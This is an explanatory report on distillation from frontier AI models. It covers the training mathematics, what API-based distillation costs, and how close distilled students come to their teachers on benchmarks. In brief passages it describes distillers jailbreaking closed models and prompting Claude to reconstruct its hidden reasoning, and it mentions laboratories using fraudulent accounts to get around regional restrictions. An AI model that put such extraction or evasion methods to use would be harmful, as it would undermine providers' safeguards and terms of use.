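# Distillation from frontier AI models: how cheaply it copies capability, and whether freezing the frontier would cap it

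## What is distillation, and how is it done through an API?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Their competitors can use it too, because anyone who can put questions to a model can save the answers and train on them. A follower, meaning a developer whose best model is behind the strongest available, can use distillation to acquire abilities that another laboratory paid to develop. Distillation also complicates proposals to halt the development of stronger AI, because followers could still train on the outputs of existing models unless the halt also closed access to them.

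### How developers make a language model

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to improve these probabilities. The first stage, pre-training, trains the model to predict the next token across trillions of words of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is a poor assistant, since it may respond to a question with more questions.

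Post-training turns the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model continues to train on next-token prediction, now using example responses that the developer wants it to reproduce. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as running a program against its tests or comparing a final number with the known answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), the standard recipe in 2022 and 2023 was SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored by a model of human preferences, but DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central in 2025.

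Models with this kind of training usually write out their reasoning before they answer. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning trace as a series of intermediate steps followed by a final answer. A student model can learn far more from the steps than from the answer alone, and providers of closed models often hide them or show only a summary.

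An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and outsiders use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), a paid connection over which a customer's software sends prompts and gets text back.

### From soft targets to plain text

Distillation got its name from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which aimed to transfer what a large, slow model (the teacher) had learned to a small, fast one (the student). The paper focused on classifiers, models that sort an input into one of several categories. A trained classifier gives a probability for every category, while an ordinary training label gives only the right one. The probabilities of the wrong categories also carry information. For example, a classifier might give a picture of a BMW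 a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but one still many times larger than its probability of being a carrot. A student that reproduces these ratios learns something about how the teacher generalises.

Very small probabilities have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues softened them. A network produces a raw score z for each category and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, where T is a temperature:

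$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At T = 1 these are the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T pulls them closer together. Teacher and student both run at the same high temperature during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, −Σ q log p, where q is the teacher's probability for a category and p the student's. If correct labels exist, a second term for those, with a lower weight, improves the result. (The soft term then needs multiplying by T², because its gradients shrink by that factor.)

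In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The small network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected its bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though it had learned about them only from the small probabilities the large network gave to 3 when shown other digits.

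A language model is also a classifier, with one category per token, and it classifies afresh at every position. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, accordingly applied the loss position by position in translation models. Write x for the prompt, y<sub>t</sub> for the token at position t, y<sub>&lt;t</sub> for the tokens before it and V for the vocabulary. The distillation loss, leaving temperature aside, is:

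$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k \in V} q(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The inner sum requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Commercial APIs for the leading closed models withhold these probabilities, along with the weights and internal activations, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, point out. At position t the customer sees a single token, which the provider's system drew according to q. The obvious stand-in for q is therefore a distribution with probability 1 on that token and 0 on all the others. With that substitution every term of the inner sum but one disappears:

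$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the loss used in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the teacher's text in place of human examples. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loss in the same way. Distillation with access to only the teacher's text is called black-box distillation.

A toy case shows what the customer loses. Suppose that the vocabulary has three words, blue, grey and green, and that the prompt is "The sky is". The teacher gives the three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1; the student, before training, gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With the full probabilities the loss is −(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.25 + 0.1 ln 0.25), or about 0.90. Through an API the teacher returns, say, "blue", and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. More telling is what each loss does to the student. A training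 step pushes each word's raw score by an amount proportional to the target probability minus the student's own:

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push with full probabilities | Push with only "blue" visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| grey | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| green | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

With full access, the student learns in one step that grey is a better answer than green. The single answer "blue" pushes both down equally. But if the customer asks ten times and gets blue seven times, grey twice and green once, the average push is +0.20 for blue, −0.05 for grey and −0.15 for green, the same as with full access.

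Sampled text is a noisy estimate of the teacher's probabilities, and Kim and Rush mention sampling from the teacher as one way to approximate their loss over whole sequences. Nobody asks the same question often enough to recover the probabilities at every position of a long answer, so the student has to learn from many similar contexts, which takes more data than training on the probabilities directly. The amount needed can still be surprisingly small. Kim and Rush trained on one translation per sentence, the most probable that a search could find. For German and English, that translation accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability on average, yet their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

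Distillation now has two meanings, which Lambert distinguishes in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training. The technical meaning is training a model to match a teacher's full distribution, while the everyday meaning is training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that the technical form is impossible through an API and that "synthetic data", meaning model-generated training data, would better describe today's practice. When laboratories accuse each other of distillation, they mean the everyday sense.

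### What developers use a teacher for

A teacher model can be used for more than imitation. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) also lists data curation, feedback, and expansion, in which the teacher turns a few examples into many. A text-only API is enough for each of these.

The best-known early case, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), combined imitation with expansion. The researchers started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people. They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write similar instructions and answer them, which produced 52,000 pairs. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on these pairs for three hours. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small and covered everyday requests such as emails, and Taori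 and colleagues noted that Alpaca made things up more readily than text-davinci-003. The whole project cost under $600, and other imitation models, such as Vicuna, followed the same approach.

Once models began to reason at length, short answers alone taught a student model little. Lambert puts the Alpaca dataset at about 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, an open collection of reasoning examples from 2025, at about 10 billion tokens for 1.2 million prompts. That is roughly 190 tokens per prompt for Alpaca and more than 8,000 for OpenThoughts 3. Distillers can collect a model's full reasoning through an API only if it returns the reasoning traces, and closed providers stopped returning them. Lambert says distillers responded by jailbreaking, which means using prompts that get round a model's restrictions, or by turning to open-weight teachers. Distillers can also ask a model to reconstruct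 its reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. The reconstruction may differ from the trace that led to the answer, but a student can still train on it.

According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, distillation matters most for this kind of imitation. It teaches a model reasoning habits before reinforcement learning begins, and it helps particularly when the model enters a new domain.

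A teacher can also supply the tasks. Lambert thinks that good prompts are often the hardest ingredient to get, especially prompts that come with an environment in which a model can later practise. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate the procedure for an agent, a model that acts through tools. One model invents a user's question (what will the weather be in Leiden this weekend, and will I need an umbrella?), a forecasting tool and the correct answer. Another model calls the tool, reads a simulated forecast and replies. A verifier then checks that the call was well formed and that the reply agrees with the forecast, and the developer keeps only the runs that pass. Anthropic reports that some distillers wanted tens of thousands of tasks from Claude for reinforcement learning. The teacher can supply all of this as text, but reinforcement learning also requires the student's own attempts at the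 tasks.

Those attempts need a score, which a teacher can provide. The developer sends the teacher the student's attempt and a rubric (a list of criteria), then uses the returned score as the reward. This can also be done through an API, and Anthropic says that one of the campaigns it detected used Claude this way. Lambert doubts that it achieves much. He calls graders during reinforcement learning messy and says the strongest models are too expensive to run at that volume. A teacher can also rank outputs. The small model Zephyr learned from the outputs of several models after a strong teacher had ranked them.

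Most distillation, according to Interconnects, is data cleaning. A developer uses a model to process and refine existing data, generating many tokens to get a few high-quality ones for training. Many different models can do this work.

On-policy distillation is the use that does need more than text. The student writes, and the teacher scores or corrects what it has written. This addresses exposure bias, a problem for students trained only on their teacher's writing, which get no practice in recovering from their own mistakes. After deployment, such a student continues from its own words, and an early mistake takes it into text unlike its training data, where more mistakes are likely. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the motivation to a 2011 result about learners that imitate an expert. If the learner studies only the expert's own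 path, a small error rate ε can in the worst case build up to a total error on the order of εT² over T steps. Consulting the expert about situations the learner has reached can reduce this to the order of εT, if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

In a common form of the method, the student is rewarded for each token it writes by the log of the teacher's probability for that token minus the log of its own. In the toy case, a student that writes "green" gets ln(0.10/0.25), about −0.92, and becomes less likely to write it again. A student that writes "blue" gets ln(0.70/0.50), about +0.34. The method therefore needs the teacher's probabilities for words the teacher did not choose, which an API that returns only text cannot provide. The two models also have to divide text into the same tokens, and Lambert thinks this is part of why the method does well within a laboratory's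 own family of models.

Researchers have looked for substitutes that work from text. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives two conditions these must meet. They must extract guidance from the teacher's words alone, and they must judge what the current student writes. Song and Zheng describe methods that train a separate discriminator network on teacher and student answers and use its judgments as the student's reward. Other methods derive a rubric for each prompt by comparing the two models' answers. Chen and colleagues' method only partly meets the second condition, because it samples the student's answers just once, before training. It pairs each with the teacher's answer to the same prompt and trains the student to prefer the teacher's. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and four students of 3 to 14 billion parameters, this matched or beat a discriminator method in 15 of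 16 comparisons and trained ten times faster. All these methods judge a response as a whole, and none recovers the teacher's probabilities for each word.

### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

None of the mathematics depends on who owns the teacher. Permission does, and so does the range of methods within reach.

Laboratories routinely distil their own models. Anthropic describes this as the normal way to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, and Interconnects credits distillation from the larger Claude Opus for much of Claude Sonnet's strength when Sonnet was the company's flagship. Because a laboratory has its own models' weights, it can use every method described above. Some developers now train separate specialist models, in mathematics or code for example, and distil them all into one final student. Lambert gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as examples.

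Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has nearly the same technical access to it as its owner, including full traces and full probabilities, and doesn't need an account that a provider could close. The licence determines what they may do with the model. Open-weight models can also be the better teachers. Lambert reports that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models, and that the best teacher was often a smaller, surprising one.

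Unauthorised distillation is distillation that breaks the teacher's terms of use. The usual breach is using the outputs to develop a competing model, which providers such as OpenAI forbid. That clause was already in force in 2023, when Taori and colleagues cited it, along with LLaMA's non-commercial licence, as a reason for restricting Alpaca to academic research. Black-box distillation for a purpose that the terms permit is authorised, even though the method is identical. The way a developer gains access to the teacher can also be a breach. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and when it accused three Chinese laboratories in February 2026, it alleged that they had used fraudulent accounts and evaded its regional restrictions, as well as violated its terms. Before then, the ban's main effect had been to make people worry. According to Interconnects, American academics and builders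 of open models worried about it a good deal in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded during 2024, and no provider had taken action against any of the smaller developers.

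## What does distillation cost, and what does it leave the follower to pay for?

A follower that distils through an API pays directly for the teacher's text and the computing time to train the student on it. Both are cheap compared with developing a leading model. The follower spends more on the other things a competitive model requires.

### The price of the teacher's text

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI computing, gives sizes for two datasets. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, to distill its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. (DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion.) MiniMax, one of the three Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused in February 2026, may have collected 10 million exchanges of about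 10,000 tokens each from Claude, or 100 billion tokens. This second figure is a rough guess. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges, and Interconnects allows up to 25,000 tokens for each, which would make 325 billion.

API providers charge one price for input tokens, which the customer sends, and a higher one for output tokens, which the model writes. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens, the Opus models just before it at $25 and the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 at $40. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a price of $50 for that model. If every token counts as output, the two datasets cost:

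| Teacher | Price per million output tokens | 4 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $80,000 | $2.0 million |
| Earlier Opus models | $25 | $100,000 | $2.5 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $160,000 | $4.0 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $200,000 | $5.0 million |

For $100,000, a follower can buy as many tokens from Claude as DeepSeek used from R1, but they won't include full reasoning traces, which closed providers hide. DeepSeek could train on R1's full traces because it owned the model.

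Several things move the real bill up or down. Let D be the number of output tokens the follower keeps, a the share it keeps of those it buys, and r the number of input tokens per output token. With p for the two prices:

$$\text{bill} = \frac{D}{a}\,\left(p_{\text{out}} + r\,p_{\text{in}}\right)$$

Discarded samples can add the most to the cost. For each reasoning prompt, DeepSeek sampled several responses, kept only the correct ones, and threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. A follower that keeps one response in four pays four times as much per usable token. Suppose it wants 4 billion usable tokens from Opus 5.5, so it has to buy 16 billion, and it sends one input token for every ten it gets back. Input costs $4 per million tokens, which adds $0.40 to the $20 price of each million output tokens, and the total is about $326,000. Anthropic halves its prices for bulk requests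 that can wait, which brings the total down to about $163,000.

Input adds little to the cost of a short math question but a lot to the cost of running an agent, because the model rereads the whole session at every step. In a 40-step session, the model might write 500 tokens at each step and a tool might send back 1,500. The output would total 20,000 tokens and cost $0.40 on Opus 5.5. The input would total 1.56 million tokens and cost $6.24 at the ordinary rate. Providers also offer caching, which means they store text the model has already processed and charge much less to reuse it. With caching, the input would cost about $0.69, still more than the output.

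If the 10,000 tokens per exchange in the MiniMax estimate include the customer's input, the table overstates the cost. If four fifths of the tokens were input, 100 billion tokens from Opus 5.5 would cost $720,000 instead of $2 million, even without caching.

Some followers may not pay the API rate. Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. A subscriber pays a flat fee, so the more text each account produces, the less each token costs. The agencies therefore advise providers to watch for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription.

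### The same data from people

Developers had to get training examples from people before models could write good ones, and they still pay experts in fields such as mathematics, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. If an expert spent an hour on each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples and earned $50 an hour, the dataset would cost $40 million. That is 400 times the $100,000 it would cost to generate the same number of tokens with a model at $25 per million. Even at ten minutes per example and $20 an hour, people would cost $2.7 million.

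Solutions written by people might also be worse training data. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that they often leave out the steps where a solver reflects on an approach or checks a result, which a reasoning model needs to learn. DeepSeek still used human annotators to check the reasoning that a model had written for everyday requests, and to create examples for tasks that had no reliable automatic score. Experts can also demonstrate things that no model can yet do, which a developer can't buy through an API.

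### An API as rented compute

A follower could avoid the API bill by running an open-weight teacher on its own chips, but Lambert argues in Interconnects that many followers lack the chips. Generating synthetic data takes a lot of computing, and American export controls limit how many advanced GPUs, the processors used for AI, Chinese labs can buy. Some of these labs have more money than they can spend on computing for research. API requests run on the provider's GPUs, so buying tokens is one of the few ways left to turn that money into compute. Lambert also thinks getting access to a banned API is far easier than smuggling in and setting up tens of thousands of GPUs.

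The reasoning applies outside China too. A large cluster is a heavy financial commitment, while a customer can stop paying for an API at any time. Lambert's example is Olmo 3, an American open model he worked on. Its developers made synthetic data using millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer, along with donated cloud credits. They could not have afforded the equivalent in GPUs. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a rental price of $2.49 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, in April 2026. At that rate, a million GPU-hours cost about $2.5 million, the same as 100 billion tokens at $25 per million, although the supercomputer uses a different type of chip.

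The follower can use the provider's GPUs only to generate text from the teacher. It can't use them, as it could a rented cluster, to update the student's weights or run the student's own attempts at a task. Still, this rented computing never appears in a count of the follower's own chips, which matters for treaties that limit compute.

### Training the student

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. In a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

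$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass over the smaller dataset takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a way to turn this into money. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and they assume that training achieves 15 to 35% of the maximum. At 25% and $2.49 an hour, the results are:

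| | 4 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² FLOP |
| GPU-hours | 860 | 21,600 |
| Cost | $2,100 | $54,000 |
| Fraction of the largest known training run | 1/650,000 | 1/26,000 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Newer models may have used more, but laboratories rarely publish these figures.

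On these assumptions, training on a million tokens costs about 54 cents, while buying them costs $20 to $50. Even at $25 per million tokens, training a dense student would cost as much as buying the tokens only if the student had about 1.5 trillion parameters. DeepSeek also reports low training costs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that all the post-training of V3, the company's general-purpose model, took 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, including distilling reasoning from a model in the R1 series.

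### What the follower still has to pay for

Distillation needs a student that is already capable. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 170 times the compute for training the 32-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens. A follower can skip pre-training by downloading an open-weight model, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but it then depends on how good a model someone else has chosen to release.

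Reinforcement learning is a separate expense. Most of its compute goes into generating attempts, and Interconnects stresses that these have to be the student's own, so the follower can't buy them from the teacher. R1's training, most of which was reinforcement learning, cost $294,000 on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for V3, $294,000 buys 147,000 GPU-hours, nearly thirty times what V3's entire post-training used.

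*DeepSeek-R1* lists three requirements for this kind of training: hard questions, a reliable way to verify the answers, and enough compute. A teacher can write the questions and even the code that tests the answers, but the follower also has to build and run the system that carries out thousands of attempts and scores them. In software engineering, each attempt took so long to evaluate that DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning, and R1 improved little on V3 at those tasks.

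Experiments cost more than any final training run. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

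The rest went to trials of new ideas, synthetic data, models that the companies never released and similar work. At $2.5 million, the Claude data would equal less than 2% of MiniMax's total. Followers might skip some experiments by learning from the leaders what works. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax's higher share fits this idea and Z.ai's does not, but they draw no firm conclusion because they have data on three companies, with wide margins of error. Distillation also requires experiments of its own, because a follower has to test which data to use and how to mix it with the rest. Interconnects reports many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

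Finally, the follower has to pay to run the finished model for its users. Each request to a small student costs little, but the total grows with the number of customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That sum covers much more than serving, but it is about 4,000 times the $2.5 million estimate for MiniMax's data. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold overall, which is less than the tenfold gap many followers face.

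### The dispute over $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, a figure that has shaped public ideas of how cheaply a follower can catch up. To get it, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounted for $5.328 million, extending the model to handle longer texts for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000. DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

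Many people nevertheless took it as the price of building a leading model. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, rejected that reading, comparing it to quoting one line from a product's list of parts as its whole cost. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. Those figures don't measure the cost of V3 either, because DeepSeek shared the machines with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and both used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* also objected to the popular reading, then added a correction noting that DeepSeek itself had said its V3 figure was incomplete.

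The American agencies made a different complaint in September 2026, calling the $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek had acquired through distillation. DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include them on purpose.

Even if the agencies are right about the data, its purchase price was probably a small part of what DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure omits. At $25 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would add 2% to that figure and 100 billion would add 45%. Most of the teacher models that the advisory lists for V3 and R1, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, also came out after DeepSeek published the figure in December 2024. They could have contributed to later versions of V3, but not to the training run that the figure covers.

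## How close does a distilled model come to its teacher?

Distilled models have come within a few points of their teachers on mathematics tests and on some computer-security tasks. They usually fall further behind on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, and the gap is wider for smaller students. Students also acquire some of their teachers' tendencies, occasionally from training data unrelated to them.

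### Early students copied style

The developers of Vicuna, one of the imitation models that followed Alpaca in 2023, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested claims like this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 or 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They judged about 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

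Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, gave a very different picture. Training on the conversations improved none of the scores for factual knowledge, coding or problem-solving, and it lowered some of them. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31 and LLaMA scored as follows:

| Training data from ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
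|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's writing style from the general conversations. Before training, LLaMA produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, about as often as a second answer from ChatGPT itself (83%). Its answers also sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT's. One student explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's usual format, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the method completely wrong. Crowdworkers who lacked the expertise or time to check could easily miss such errors.

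Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly helps it use them. Their imitation data amounted to perhaps a thousandth of the data used in pre-training, so they did not expect it to close the gap. Using a larger base model raised scores far more than adding conversations did. But the last row of the table shows an exception for narrow skills, where 6,000 well-chosen examples raised the 13B student's score from 20 to 27, more than halfway to ChatGPT's.

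### What reasoning traces changed

A fact in a training example helps with questions about that fact, but a method, such as checking a result in a second way, can help with problems the student has never seen. Reasoning traces contain many methods, and DeepSeek's experiment with R1 showed how much a student could gain from them. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models on the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, and tested them on the same benchmarks as R1.

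AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students, and MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty. GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. The scores in *DeepSeek-R1* are percentages of correct first attempts, averaged over repeated samples:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
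|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

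The 32B student reached 91% of R1's score on AIME, 97% on MATH-500 and 87% on GPQA. The smallest student, at 1.5B, reached 86% on MATH-500, 47% on GPQA and only 36% on AIME. Its GPQA figure overstates how close it came to R1, because each question has four options and guessing gets about 25% right. The 1.5B student scored about 9 points above that level, and R1 scored 46 points above it.

Losses are smallest on MATH-500 partly because its problems are too easy to reveal much difference between good models. Even GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, gets three quarters of them right. DeepSeek also trained the 32B base model with reinforcement learning and no teacher. That version scored 91.6 on MATH-500, less than 3 points below the distilled one, but 47.0 on AIME, more than 25 points below.

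AIME problems need long solutions, and one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. Small students make more mistakes, but many of them have learned the right approach. DeepSeek had each model answer every AIME problem 64 times and took its most common answer. This raised the 7B student's score from 55.5 to 83.3, level with the 32B student and close to R1's 86.7. A follower willing to pay for repeated attempts could therefore get more out of a small student than the table shows.

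GPQA depends more on knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology. The 70B Llama student did better on it than the 32B Qwen student, despite doing worse on AIME. A larger model has more room for facts, and the pattern fits what Gudibande and colleagues saw with Natural Questions. Epoch AI found from the same results that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, and considered the difference a good reason not to rely on any one benchmark. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept its teacher's broad range of abilities.

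Traces account for only part of the improvement since 2023. DeepSeek's dataset was also nearly thirty times the size of Gudibande and colleagues' largest, and Qwen2.5 was a much stronger starting point than the first LLaMA.

### Summaries and bare answers

A follower that distils a closed model usually gets less than a full trace. To find out how much this matters, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the outputs of three commercial models. These outputs contained summaries of the models' reasoning. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the harder MATH:

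| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions with bare answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Summaries from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Summaries from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On GSM8K, nearly all of the gain came from the summaries. Its word problems take several steps of arithmetic, and a student trained only on answers learns to reply immediately without working through those steps. On MATH, the summaries added only 1 to 5 points over the answers alone.

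Full traces work somewhat better than summaries. In another of Allouah and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, the same student reached 58% when trained on full traces from a 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. That teacher is far weaker than the commercial models but produced a slightly better student, presumably because its full reasoning was available. Since the difference is slight, summaries evidently keep much of what a student needs for easy problems. The student was small and each test used only about 5,000 training problems, so the experiment can't show how close a laboratory could get with a large student and billions of tokens.

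### Larger students and longer tasks

Much of the commercial value of current models comes from using them as agents on long tasks. To distil an agent, the developer trains the student on trajectories, which are records of everything the teacher did and what its tools returned.

The closest match so far comes from computer security. *CyberForge* (2026) planted vulnerabilities in software projects, recorded GPT-5.4-mini working on them, and used about 1,200 of the recordings to train models from Google's open-weight Gemma 4 family. On a separate benchmark, SEC-bench, the 31B student rose from 58.0% to 72.7%, within 1.3 points of the teacher. The 12B student rose from 8.7% to 16.7%, still more than 55 points behind the teacher. Apparently a student needs to be fairly good at a long task before it can learn the rest from a teacher's recordings.

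The stronger teacher also accounted for only part of the 31B student's 14.7-point gain. The student still improved by 6.7 points when trained on trajectories from a Gemma model, so training on successful attempts helps even when they come from the student's own model family.

Distillation works better when the student trains on the teacher's successful attempts. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as the teacher for tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Training on attempts that a checker had verified raised the student's score on the TB2 benchmark from 47.9% to 53.9%. Training instead on the same quantity of failed attempts from the same teacher lowered it to 46.8%. A follower that collects an agent's text through an API therefore also needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded.

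Training on verified data does not always produce a clear improvement. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trained an 8B student on a 27B teacher's verified trajectories for programming tasks. The student solved 23 of 46 tasks on average, against 20 for the untrained model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The test was too small to rule out a real benefit. It was clearer that training on all of the teacher's actions did worse than training only on its edits to files.

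A better teacher doesn't guarantee a better student. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) gave several teachers the same questions and trained a student on each one's answers. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the benchmark CL-bench but produced the weakest student, which scored 19.7. Qwen3.8-2.4T scored 23.9 and produced the best student, which scored 22.8. Kimi-K3's student was about 7 points behind its teacher and Qwen's was about 1 point behind, so a lab copying a stronger model can't predict the result from the teacher's score.

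### Do distilled models do well only on benchmarks?

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House argued that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. If that is right, the scores above would overstate what a follower gains.

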